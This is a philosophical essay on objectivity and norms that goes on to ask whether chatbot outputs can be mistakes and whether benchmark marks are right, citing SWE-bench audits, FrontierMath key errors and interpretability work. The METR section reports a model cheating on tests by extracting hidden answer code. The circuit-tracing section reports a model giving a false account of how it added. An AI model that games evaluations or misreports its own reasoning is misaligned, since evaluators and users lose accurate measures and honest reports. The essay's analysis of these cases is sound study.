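Both truth and fit can depend on us. When Anna thinks that the salt is to the right of the pepper, the truth of her thought depends on where she is sitting. Dasgupta's example for fit is the off-side rule in football, where "the striker is off-side" is true independently of us but its fit depends on us. Roughly, a striker is off-side if she is closer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player when a team-mate passes to her. Whether she is off-side depends only on where the players are, and the referee can get it wrong, as the villagers did with Ben's archery score. But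 people invented this concept for a game they enjoy. Under the rules of 1866, the striker had to be closer to the goal than the third-last opponent, and nothing apart from us makes the current rule better than that one.

Dasgupta contrasts this with "electrons are negatively charged". Many philosophers think electrons are a kind of thing that exists whether or not anyone recognises it. If so, this judgment may be true independently of us and also fit independently of us.

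### Three premises

Dasgupta's argument has three premises:

1. A judgment is fully objective only if both its truth and its fit are independent of anyone's point of view.
2. A judgment's fit can be independent of us only if there is an irreducible norm about how to think.
3. A judgment's truth can be independent of us, in the sense that matters, only if some concepts fit independently of us.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the distinction between objective and subjective is meant to help us see how far our opinions reflect the world and how far they reflect what we bring to it. Suppose a football fan thinks that the off-side rule is part of the structure of the world. He will think that the players of 1866 were using the wrong rule, and that people who play basketball are making the same kind of mistake as people who think that pigs fly. When the fan learns that we chose the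 rule because it suits us, he gets a more accurate picture of the world and his place in it.

But the fan was wrong about why football has the off-side rule, not about whether any particular striker was off-side. So we could reserve "objective" for judgments whose truth is independent of us, and treat our choice of concepts as a separate matter. The third premise is meant to rule out this response.

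To say that a judgment's truth depends on the world and not on us, we have to draw a line between the world and us. Suppose I see a square and think, "This figure is square." The truth of my thought seems to depend only on the figure. But if the figure is square, then I have the property of being such that the figure is square. We regard this as a fact about the figure. Another community might count it as a feature of the thinker, and by their reckoning the truth of my thought depends on me. Dasgupta says that if the world has no divisions of its own, their line is as legitimate as ours, though he agrees it would strike us as insane. We can't object that only mental features belong to a thinker's point of view, because left and right depend on the thinker's location, which isn't a mental feature.

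He concludes that the line between thinker and world must be "joint-carving", meaning that it matches one of the world's own divisions. Otherwise, a judgment that is true independently of us is independent only of us as we happen to define ourselves.

One might reply that we can test for independence by changing our minds. The villagers can change which greeting is correct by responding differently, but they can't make an oblong table square that way. Dasgupta could answer that we chose this test because we care about what we can change by changing our minds. That is true, so he is right if objectivity must owe nothing to our interests, but it is less clear why we should require that.

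### Why the right concepts need a norm

The theory that David Lewis used against quus supports the remaining premise. On this theory, things that share a natural property really are alike. "Natural" is a technical term here, and its opposite is "gerrymandered", not "normative" or "supernatural". Sider (2022), a leading defender of the theory, explains in *Dasgupta's Detonation* that Lewis thought the perfectly natural properties are few and fundamental. Other properties are natural to some degree, and green is more natural than grue.

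Dasgupta says that the theory so far is pure metaphysics and has no implications for how anyone should think. To explain why geologists should use "green" instead of "grue", its defenders have to add that it is right to think in terms of natural properties, and this must be true independently of us.

Dasgupta imagines the Gruesters, whose lives go better when they think in terms of grue. If it is right for us to think in terms of green because our lives go better when we do, then it would be right for the Gruesters to think in terms of grue, and neither way of thinking would be right independently of everyone.

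Suppose instead that rightness has nothing to do with how anybody's life goes, and belongs to concepts of natural properties. Instead of our concept of rightness, the Gruesters might have a concept of "grightness", which belongs to concepts such as grue. (Eklund examined such alternative normative concepts in *Choosing Normative Concepts*.) Then, whatever anyone thinks, "green" is the right concept to use and "grue" is the gright one. We would like to say that rightness is the better concept, but the theory was supposed to explain which concepts are better independently of us.

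Dasgupta thinks only a further fact could break this tie. He calls it "normative significance" and argues that it can't consist in anything else. Suppose natural properties have it because of some feature N. The Gruesters' favourite properties will have a parallel feature, G, so N must matter in a way that G doesn't. If N matters only because of another feature, the same problem recurs. So something must matter without anything else making it matter.

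One might look for a difference between green and grue in what exists. The philosopher David Armstrong held that certain properties correspond to universals, which are entities in their own right. Perhaps there is a universal for green but none for grue, and the Gruesters have no rival entity to appeal to. Dasgupta compares this universal to an appendage attached to the property of being green, and asks why an appendage should make it right to think in terms of green.

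If the three premises are true, then someone who says it is fully objective that electrons are negatively charged has to accept at least one norm that no natural fact fixes, which makes her a non-naturalist about norms. Dasgupta doesn't believe in such norms, so he gives up full objectivity, but he recognises that others might prefer to keep it and accept the norm.

### Privileged properties without an "ought"

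A naturalist might accept that some properties are natural in Lewis's sense without adding that we ought to think in terms of them. Natural properties also have a role in accounts of duplication, laws of nature, reference and the structure of space and time, which Sider (2024) discusses in *Crash Course on Naturalness*. A geologist who opened a box of gremeralds in 2060 might find emeralds mixed with sapphires, and these would be different minerals whether or not she ought to sort them.

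Sider doesn't take this option. He agrees with Dasgupta that someone who believes in natural properties also has to believe that it is objectively better to theorise in terms of them, and asks why they would otherwise matter. But whether she needs this second belief depends on what she wants natural properties for. We don't need an "ought" to say that stones resemble each other, but we do need one to say that the Gruesters are making a mistake even though everything they say is true. A naturalist could stop saying that they are making a mistake. She would then mean less by "objective" than Dasgupta does, but she would still think that the difference between green and grue is a difference in the stones and not just in us.

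Sider tries to keep the "ought" and explain it. He was answering Dasgupta's *Realism and the Absence of Value*, which argued that nobody can account for the value philosophers attach to notions like naturalness. Sider sketches an answer on which scientists ought to look for simple generalisations about natural properties because their world contains many true ones. Similarly, one might say it is reasonable to expect the future to resemble the past because, in our world, it generally does.

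Dasgupta can invent a rival to this "ought", which Sider calls "shmought". Scientists *shmought* to look for simple generalisations about properties like grue. Sider replies that a rival meaning threatens objectivity only under certain conditions, which he illustrates with two cases:

- Some bars serve a sour green apple drink in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini. We could easily have used "martini" so as to include the drink or exclude it, and neither meaning is more natural. Whether the drink is a martini is therefore not an objective question.
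- Suppose there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars. We could have used "lithium" for all lithium except that atom, and "there is lithium on Mars" would then have been false. But that meaning is so unnatural that it doesn't make the question any less objective.

On this view, a statement isn't objective if its truth value would change under another meaning that does the same job and is at least as natural. "Shmought" is much less natural than "ought", so Sider thinks he can ignore it.

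This answer gives naturalists a consistent position, but it relies on naturalness to decide which meanings count. The Gruesters could use their own favourite properties to show that "shmought" is the one that matters. Dasgupta similarly says in his later chapter that we can't break the tie by declaring our concept of rightness joint-carving. Sider anticipates the difficulty. He says that bringing in the Gruesters' standard changes the subject, and that he aims to defend realism about natural properties, not to convince doubters. So a naturalist who already believes in natural properties doesn't have to accept Dasgupta's irreducible norm, but Sider's reply gives doubters no new reason to believe in such properties.

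In *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, Andrews (2023) also defends realism, with an account of normativity that doesn't try to explain the value of natural properties. This may satisfy a realist, but a naturalist would still want to know whether the unexplained norm is a natural fact.

In *Naturalness by Law*, Gómez Sánchez gives the least demanding response. She holds that a property is natural if it appears in a law of nature, and she counts generalisations such as "spinach is iron-rich" as laws if we can rely on them to predict and explain. She expects the reasons for caring about natural properties to include facts about us, such as that we act, value the truth and can know only so much. If this makes her notion "parochial" or not objective enough, she says, "then so be it". She thinks this would matter only if it undermined the authority of the principles we use to reason from experience,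 and she isn't convinced that it does.

This seems right. We have good reason to expect the next emerald to be green, and learning that the Gruesters have a different concept of a good reason doesn't take ours away. Her response shows that someone can believe in privileged properties without believing in irreducible norms, though it doesn't restore full objectivity as Dasgupta defines it.

### A line of our own

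Dasgupta allows that judgments can be objective in what he calls a thin sense, in which they reflect the world and not us, given where we happen to draw the line. This is enough for most purposes. A surveyor can say that the height of a hill doesn't depend on what the landowner thinks, and an anthropologist can say that the correctness of a greeting does depend on what the villagers do. Neither has to show that the world itself distinguishes thinkers from everything else. People can also care about a distinction without thinking it is part of nature, as football fans care whether a striker was offside.

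Brandom also thinks that we draw the line between the social and the objective. In 1979 he argued that this difference is itself social, and his later work treats objectivity as a matter of authority, which is a normative notion. So he and Dasgupta both connect objectivity with norms, but Brandom thinks people create the relevant norms by what they do, whereas Dasgupta thinks full objectivity would need a norm nobody created. Since Brandom thinks all authority comes from social practice, he would have to say that no such norm could exist.

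They therefore disagree about what we lose. Brandom thinks we can give up the idea that the difference has to be objective and still say that there were photons before there were people. Dasgupta can say this too, in the thin sense. But he thinks the distinction was supposed to tell us which of our opinions show the world as it is in itself, and it can't do so if the distinction is only ours. We and the world would then be a single whole, divided only by an arbitrary line.

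"Arbitrary" seems too strong. A community that counted a table's shape as a feature of the thinker would still have to measure the table to find out whether it was square. If its members kept track of which things they could change just by agreeing to treat them differently, they would be drawing our distinction between the social and the objective, whatever they called it. They would have a practical reason to draw it even if there were no irreducible norm requiring them to.

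The off-side rule also shows a gap in Brandom's argument. People invented the concept of being off-side, but it isn't up to them whether a particular striker is off-side. In the same way, we may have invented the distinction between the social and the objective without getting to decide whether a greeting is social or a galaxy is objective. Brandom needs the stronger claim that whether a stranger's behaviour is a social practice at all depends on how some community treats it, and our having invented the distinction doesn't support that.

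## Can an AI system's output be a mistake, or only an effect of causes?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Suppose Dora has two bills from a builder, for £36 and £59. She asks a chatbot that runs on a language model for the total, and it prints "36 + 59 = 85". She pays him £85, and he complains that she still owes him £10. Dora says the chatbot made a mistake. An engineer replies that every step in the computer had a cause, and that the program could not have printed 95, just as a branch that groaned could not have been silent.

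### Three judgments about a wrong sum

The engineer may be right about the causes without contradicting Dora, who could mean any of these things:

- The sentence "36 + 59 = 85" is false.
- The chatbot failed to do what its users need it to do.
- The chatbot made a mistake for which it is answerable.

To find out whether the sentence is false, Dora only needs to know what the signs mean and do the sum. Who or what produced the sentence makes no difference.

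To judge that the chatbot failed, she also needs a standard for chatbots, but that standard can come entirely from the people who use them. A thermometer that shows 20 °C in melting ice has failed because people use it to measure temperature, and nobody thinks the thermometer itself had a duty to get it right. The users' standard can also differ from the truth. If a man sets his clock ten minutes fast so that he won't miss his train, the clock shows the wrong time but does what he wants. Mallory (2023) argues that chatbots can give us knowledge much as scientific instruments and measuring devices do. If so, we can rely on a chatbot, and complain when it fails, without supposing that it has told us anything.

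Holding someone answerable involves more than comparing his work with a standard of one's own. If Dora's bookkeeper forgets to carry and writes 85, she can ask him why he wrote it. She expects him to correct it and perhaps to check the other sums he did that day. She thinks he was himself bound to get the sum right, though she needn't think the slip was a moral failing.

The judgments come apart in other cases too:

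| Case | Is what it shows false? | Did it fail its users? | Is it, or he, answerable for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer shows 20 °C in melting ice | Yes | Yes | No |
| A teacher asks a chatbot for a wrong sum to use in an exercise, and it prints "36 + 59 = 85" | Yes | No | No |
| A bookkeeper forgets to carry and writes "36 + 59 = 85" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dora asks a chatbot for the total, and it prints "36 + 59 = 85" | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

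Only the judgment about answerability requires the chatbot to be subject to norms in its own right. The fact that its makers trained it to give correct answers isn't enough to show that it is. The thermometer's makers also designed it to show the correct temperature. Their purpose explains why we call the thermometer broken, but it doesn't make the thermometer answerable to anybody.

### How a model added 36 and 59

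In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, correctly added 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method. The researchers build a "replacement model" by swapping parts of the original for components that are easier to interpret, and they follow the computation there. They label these components, which they call features, by the inputs that activate them and the outputs they promote.

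Researchers found that the model added the two numbers by two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, with features for numbers of about the right size leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 leading to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

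The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It printed the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced the answer again in this longer exchange, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a different way.

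The trace explains why the model printed 95 and not 94, and it gives us a reason to think that the printed explanation was false. It also lets us predict what would happen if the mechanism were different. The feature for 6 and 9 was active even in texts that don't look like sums, including a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to supply the year of publication, which for this journal is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

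The causal account explains 1998 just as well as it explains 1995, because each is what those features produce. To say that 1998 is wrong, we have to treat the output as a date in a citation and know when the article came out. If the journal had skipped a year, the same features could have produced a number that was correct as a sum but wrong as a date, and we couldn't tell from the trace which standard to use.

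It may seem that the trace does mention the standard, since one of its labels is "the sum ends in 5". But the researchers chose that label because they were already reading the model's inputs and outputs as arithmetic. They could have described the same component by its connections and its level of activity. The causal story would have been no less complete, although hardly anyone could have followed it. (It is also a story about the replacement model, which only approximates the real one. The researchers checked parts of it by changing features in this way, but they think their method misses some of what goes on.)

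Reading the output as arithmetic also lets us compare systems that work differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which manipulates these helices somewhat like adding hours by turning a clock hand. A child who adds by carrying uses a different method. A causal explanation of one of these adders does little to explain the others, but 85 would be the wrong answer from any of them.

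None of this counts against naturalism. Whether 95 is the right answer depends on what 36 and 59 add up to, and on whether "+" means addition here. A naturalist can look for the meaning of "+" in how people use the sign and correct one another. The trace doesn't show that meaning because it covers only the machine.

When she turns to the people, she will face Kripke's problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) argues from this problem that a language model based solely on finite, past uses can't capture what a word means. But Kripke's sceptic was originally asking about people, so the problem is specific to language models only if people have more to go on than past uses.

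### Conforming to a rule and following it

A teacher who saw only the answer 95 couldn't tell whether the model had carried the 1. The model conformed to the rule for carrying, since 95 is the answer that rule gives. But if the trace is accurate, the model didn't follow the rule, because it got to 95 in another way. It may still have followed a more general rule, such as "answer with the sum". Many people who add in their heads can't say accurately how they do it.

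In *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*, Stout offers a way to draw the distinction. Iron is sensitive to moisture and subject to the rule that it rusts in moist air, but it isn't sensitive to the rule itself. If scientists wrote a different rule in their textbooks, iron would rust as before. But a rational agent is sensitive to the rules themselves, so her behaviour changes when they do.

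Brandom holds in *Making It Explicit* that people act on their acknowledgement of a rule and not directly on the rule. Stout objects that this puts an attitude between the rule and the action, which makes the action look like a mere effect of the attitude. On Stout's own account, an agent's behaviour is subject to one further rule, to do what the other rules say.

By this test, chatbots seem closer to agents than to iron. If Dora tells a chatbot to round every total up to the next ten, it will usually print 100 for her two bills instead of 95. A thermostat also changes what it does when somebody turns its dial, but it responds only to the dial, whereas the chatbot will respond to Dora's instruction in many wordings, and often to a few examples with no instruction at all. If responding to rules this flexibly is enough for following them, chatbots sometimes follow rules.

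Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Wittgenstein and Brandom to argue that following a rule means taking part in a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. On his view, a machine can therefore match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. He accepts that we can judge a model's output to be wrong, but says the model has made no commitment whose failure would count as its own mistake.

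Fenoglio thinks the most direct challenge to his view comes from research on whether models can report their own internal states. In one experiment he discusses, Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activity and measured the effect on the model's reports about itself. Lindsey found a limited and highly unreliable form of introspective awareness, so the model's false account of carrying the 1 may not be typical of everything models output about themselves. Fenoglio answers that even a reliable report would show only that one state of the system causes another. This seems right as far as it goes, since a fuel gauge can reliably report the level in the tank without making any commitment.

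### Is a chatbot one of us?

Brandom's 1979 paper points to a different conclusion from the one Fenoglio draws from Brandom's later work. In the 1979 paper, the only obstacle to translating something, and so holding it to our norms, is how strained the translation would be. Translating a chatbot involves very little strain, because it already produces English sentences and can usually give a relevant reason when we ask for one.

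Chatbots also do well on the test Brandom gives there for having learned a language. A speaker must be able to produce new sentences that the community considers appropriate, and to understand other people's new sentences, which she shows by making inferences the community considers appropriate. A chatbot that reads Dora's bills and prints that she can't pay both with a fifty-pound note has made such an inference.

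We would then decide, rather than discover, whether the chatbot belongs to our community. Suppose two firms use the same chatbot for their accounts. In one, the staff treat it as a calculator and report wrong sums to the supplier as faults. In the other, they ask it to justify its figures, keep a list of its commitments, and trust it less when it doesn't meet them. On the 1979 view, the chatbot is answerable for its sums only in the second firm, and neither firm has overlooked a fact about it.

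That makes membership too easy. A community may be able to decide whom to hold answerable, but it can't decide that doing so will have any effect. When Dora holds her bookkeeper to the norms of arithmetic, he usually does something about it, such as checking his other sums. Suppose the chatbot keeps no record from one conversation to the next, and nobody uses the complaints to alter it. Then the second firm's reproaches make no difference to what it does in later conversations, and the staff are in much the same position as villagers who scold a tree. Scolding the chatbot makes more sense if it keeps a record of its errors and works more carefully where it has gone wrong before.

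Fenoglio rejects the easy view for another reason. He says that in any exchange between a person and a language model, only people enforce what counts as correct, only people are accountable, and an output has practical standing only if people take it up. This holds however capable the model is, and he insists that no evidence about its behaviour could show that it had undertaken a commitment. Undertaking one means having a position in a practice where participants assess each other, which is different from having an ability.

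But if a practice confers this position, it is hard to see why people couldn't confer it on a machine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so. His argument therefore gives good reason not to infer from a chatbot's good performance alone that it is answerable, but it doesn't show that no AI system could be.

### Do chatbots assert anything?

Much of the recent philosophical debate is about assertion. If Dora's bookkeeper asserts that she owes £85, she can challenge him, and she can hold it against him if he is wrong. If chatbots assert things, they would seem to be answerable for what they assert.

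In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity is capable of assertion only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. The second requirement comes from their view that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only learned to continue text doesn't meet the first requirement, because its outputs have the function of continuing the text, whether or not they describe anything. Developers often train a model further to make its outputs correct or faithful to a source. Butlin and Viebahn think such a model may meet the first requirement but still fails the second.

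Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements fit the difference between failing users and being answerable. Training for correctness gives us a standard by which the output 85 is a failure, but making the chatbot answerable takes something more. It is harder to say what counts as a sanction. When a user marks an answer as bad and the developers later retrain the model, its outputs may change, just as the bookkeeper's habits do. But adjusting a thermometer also changes its readings, and nobody thinks this punishes it. A sanction in their sense seems to require something that matters to the one sanctioned, or at least something like the loss of standing that a careless bookkeeper suffers. Today's chatbots may have nothing to lose in this way, even if later systems do.

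People can also use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf, which Butlin and Viebahn call proxy assertions. If the builder puts a chatbot on his website and it quotes Dora a price, he has arguably quoted her that price. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't solve the problem in general. Speech creates commitments that one party owes to another, and for some chatbot outputs there may be no suitable person to owe them. Perhaps nobody at the company that made Dora's chatbot has ever heard of her or her bills. The paper concludes that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either these machines don't speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

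Dora's case doesn't require us to accept either option. The company sold a product that adds badly, and it can be responsible for that without having told her anything. It would be harder to say this about a chatbot that appeared to promise her something.

In 2024, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued on Kantian grounds that language models don't speak. On his view, speaking is a form of action, and acting requires intentions, which require goals of one's own. Organisms have such goals because they maintain themselves, while artefacts have only the purposes their makers gave them. He compares a language model to a tortoise whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the solution to a walker's problem. The tortoise hasn't told the walker anything. Gubelmann admits that ChatGPT is far more likely than a tortoise to give good advice, but he doesn't think this makes it any more of a speaker.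 He adds that a machine that acquired its own goals would no longer be artificial in Kant's sense.

Unlike the tortoise's tracks, a chatbot's answers aren't a coincidence. This difference matters when we ask whether to rely on the answers, but Gubelmann can say that we also rely on thermometers. His argument about origins is weaker. Children get many of their goals from their parents, so it isn't obvious why a goal that somebody else gave to a system can never become the system's own.

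Philosophers who accept Brandom's theory of meaning disagree about language models too. His theory, inferentialism, explains a sentence's meaning by its role in inferences. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that the theory suits these models, though perhaps not always in Brandom's own version. That version, strong inferentialism, counts the move from seeing a tomato to calling it red as part of the role of "red", and a model trained only on text can't make that move. Such a model may fit only "hyper-inferentialism", on which moves from sentence to sentence are enough, while a model that also takes in images could fit Brandom's version. But even if a model's sentences have all the right inferential connections, that doesn't settle who is committed to them. A logic textbook is full of good inferences, and we hold its author responsible for them, not the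 book. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, asks whether a chatbot could be a genuine user of language without being responsible for what it produces.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) relies on a more empirical premise, that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. It argues that understanding other minds requires a causal theory, and that nobody can perform speech acts without understanding other minds. If a later system did learn causal relations, this argument wouldn't apply to it, but Fenoglio's still would.

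Other philosophers hesitate to pick a side. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) presents strong reasons both for and against thinking that current chatbots make assertions. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that people in this debate conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. Schlangen (2025) points out that if only persons can assert, someone who is sure that language models aren't persons will conclude that they don't assert, while someone who is sure that they do assert will conclude that they are persons. He himself thinks that chatbots produce only "loose talk".

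### What depends on naturalism

We can judge that "36 + 59 = 85" is false without settling who is right about naturalism. Naturalists and non-naturalists disagree about what makes "+" mean addition, but they get the same answer when they add up Dora's bills.

The more serious objection to this judgment comes from the philosophy of language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. If the output has no meaning, it isn't false. Some philosophers reply that a system needs much less than this to use words with their usual meanings. But even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, Dora can still say all she needs to, which is that the sentence "36 + 59 = 85", as people use it, is false, and that anyone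 who took the chatbot's output as a guide to her bills would end up with a false belief.

We can also judge that the chatbot failed its users without taking a side on naturalism. A naturalist will say that the users' standard is a fact about what they want and how they respond to wrong totals. A non-naturalist may add that no such fact implies that anybody ought to fix the chatbot. Both can agree that the chatbot fell short of what its users needed, just as they can agree about the thermometer in the ice.

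Neither view settles whether the chatbot is answerable. A naturalist who agreed with Butlin and Viebahn would investigate whether people can sanction it. If she found that they can't, she might conclude that it made no mistake of its own. A non-naturalist could accept her findings and still think the question is unanswered. She might hold, for example, that anything with beliefs ought to avoid contradicting itself, whether or not anyone can punish it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms that require only coherence apply to language models. If they do, a chatbot that printed 95 in one line and 85 in the next might be violating a norm that applies to it and not just to its users. A naturalist could also say this if she thought that such norms were facts about what it takes to have beliefs.

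The two sides can agree on whether the chatbot is answerable, but they disagree about what could settle the question. Brandom's 1979 view differs from both in leaving it to a community's decision. Dora can ask the company for a chatbot that adds correctly before that question is settled, and she owes the builder ten pounds in any case.

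## When evaluators mark an AI system's output right, is it right?

Dora decides to send the builder his ten pounds with an apology, and asks the chatbot to write the letter. Suppose ten people rate the chatbot's work. They all mark the letter as polite, and they all add carelessly and mark £85 as the right total for the two bills. If they are typical of the people who will read the letter, they can hardly be wrong about its politeness, because a letter is polite among those people if they take it to be. But they are wrong about the total, whether or not the chatbot is responsible for it.

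Companies use these marks, given by people and by programs, to compare and train AI systems. How useful a mark is depends on who has final authority on what it measures.

### Which community?

Each newspaper has its own house style. If the editors want "per cent" and the chatbot writes "%", the chatbot has got the style wrong, though "%" might be right at another paper. The editors decide which style is right, so an evaluator only has to find out which paper the article is for.

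It is harder to find the right community for politeness. Suppose seven of the raters think Dora's letter is polite and three think it is curt. All of them may be right by the standards of their own communities, because the three come from a town where such a short apology is an insult. If the builder comes from the same town, Dora should listen to the three, and a majority vote would mislead her. Where the raters come from doesn't matter when they judge the total.

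Experts often have to judge both social and objective facts in one document. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from a test in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI garbage", according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Mathematicians as a group are the final authority on whether a paper is readable and cites enough, since papers are written for them to use, but not on whether its proof is valid.

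Referees sometimes judge an answer's correctness separately from its citations. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports a trial in which AI systems attempted ten hard problems. Two or three referees graded each answer from "essentially flawless" to "rejected". When an answer needed revision, they noted whether the reason was a mathematical mistake or inadequate citation.

People can get into trouble by confusing the two. The mathematician Thomas Bloom marks some of Paul Erdős's problems as open on his website. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Bloom is the authority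 on which problems are open in his sense, but not on whether anybody has solved them.

### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies widely used to compare AI models. In each problem, the model gets a description of a fault in real software and the code from before the fix. The model writes a repair and passes if the repaired code passes tests that the model can't see. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

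OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. At least 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent) had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One description said that a program should use Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a repair that met the description in full would fail if it used another name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. Models often fixed the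 described fault but failed because of the other two.

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the share of faulty problems in the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about one in six problems in the set would still be faulty.

The tests were not the original standard for a correct repair, so the engineers could discover that the tests were wrong by checking whether a given repair did what the description asked for. If a correct repair, for the purposes of the benchmark, were defined as one that passes, the tests would be infallible, much as Ben is the archery champion once the time for protests has passed. But then people could no longer use a score to judge how well a model repairs software, which is what they wanted to know.

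Passing the tests can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of its 731 public problems.

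Answer keys in mathematics can be just as bad. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A program compares the model's answer with the key. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about one problem in twenty needed correcting. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The new version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. All the models' scores went up, though *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says their ranking stayed similar.

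If the key says 14 and the right answer is 15, a model that answers 15 loses the point, and everyone who trusts the key will agree that it should. But the key only records the answer somebody worked out, and anyone with enough skill can work the problem out again. Some mistakes can be found without solving the problem. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first public example made no sense as stated, which apparently nobody had reported before. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed, and Epoch AI now shows a corrected version.

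When AI systems flag a possible error in the answer key used to mark other AI systems, the flag is only a reason to look at the problem again. The person who looks needs an argument that one answer is right. This keeps the process from being circular, as it would be if Epoch AI had changed an answer just because several models gave a different one.

Some problems don't need an answer key. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that nobody has solved, chosen so that a computer can check any proposed solution. Even if nobody knows the factors of a very large number, anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

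### Three scores for one model

Sometimes the answers are clear but people have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time.

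The model often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depends heavily on how it scores such attempts:

| What METR does with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
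|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR decides what counts as success, just as the villagers decided how many points each ring on the target is worth. But whether the model extracted the hidden code doesn't depend on METR's decision, and METR could have missed other attempts at cheating.

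An employer who wants working software has reason to follow the usual rule and count cheating as failure, because a program that passes the tests without working is useless to her. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, in which case the rule underestimates its ability. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids counting them as either successes or failures, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

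METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR can decide how to calculate its own statistic, but that decision doesn't determine what the model can do.

### What a proof checker settles

The day after OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The sign would still have been wrong even if every mathematician had approved the three manuscripts.

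In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that her subject is founded on objective truth and that mathematicians have for centuries agreed on what is true by consensus. Both claims can be right if mathematicians use consensus to find out what is true and if their agreement doesn't make it true.

About 42 per cent of the main results in the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, unless Lean itself has a bug. This doesn't depend on anyone's approval. But people still have to judge whether the theorem in the code is the one they meant.

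*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difficulty using the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. In other words, there is a point where the function is at least as high as it is at every point in the set. Swapping the order of "there is a point" and "every point" gives "for every point, there is a point where the function is at least as high". That is true of any function, since one can choose the same point both times. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might think Lean had verified the original theorem.

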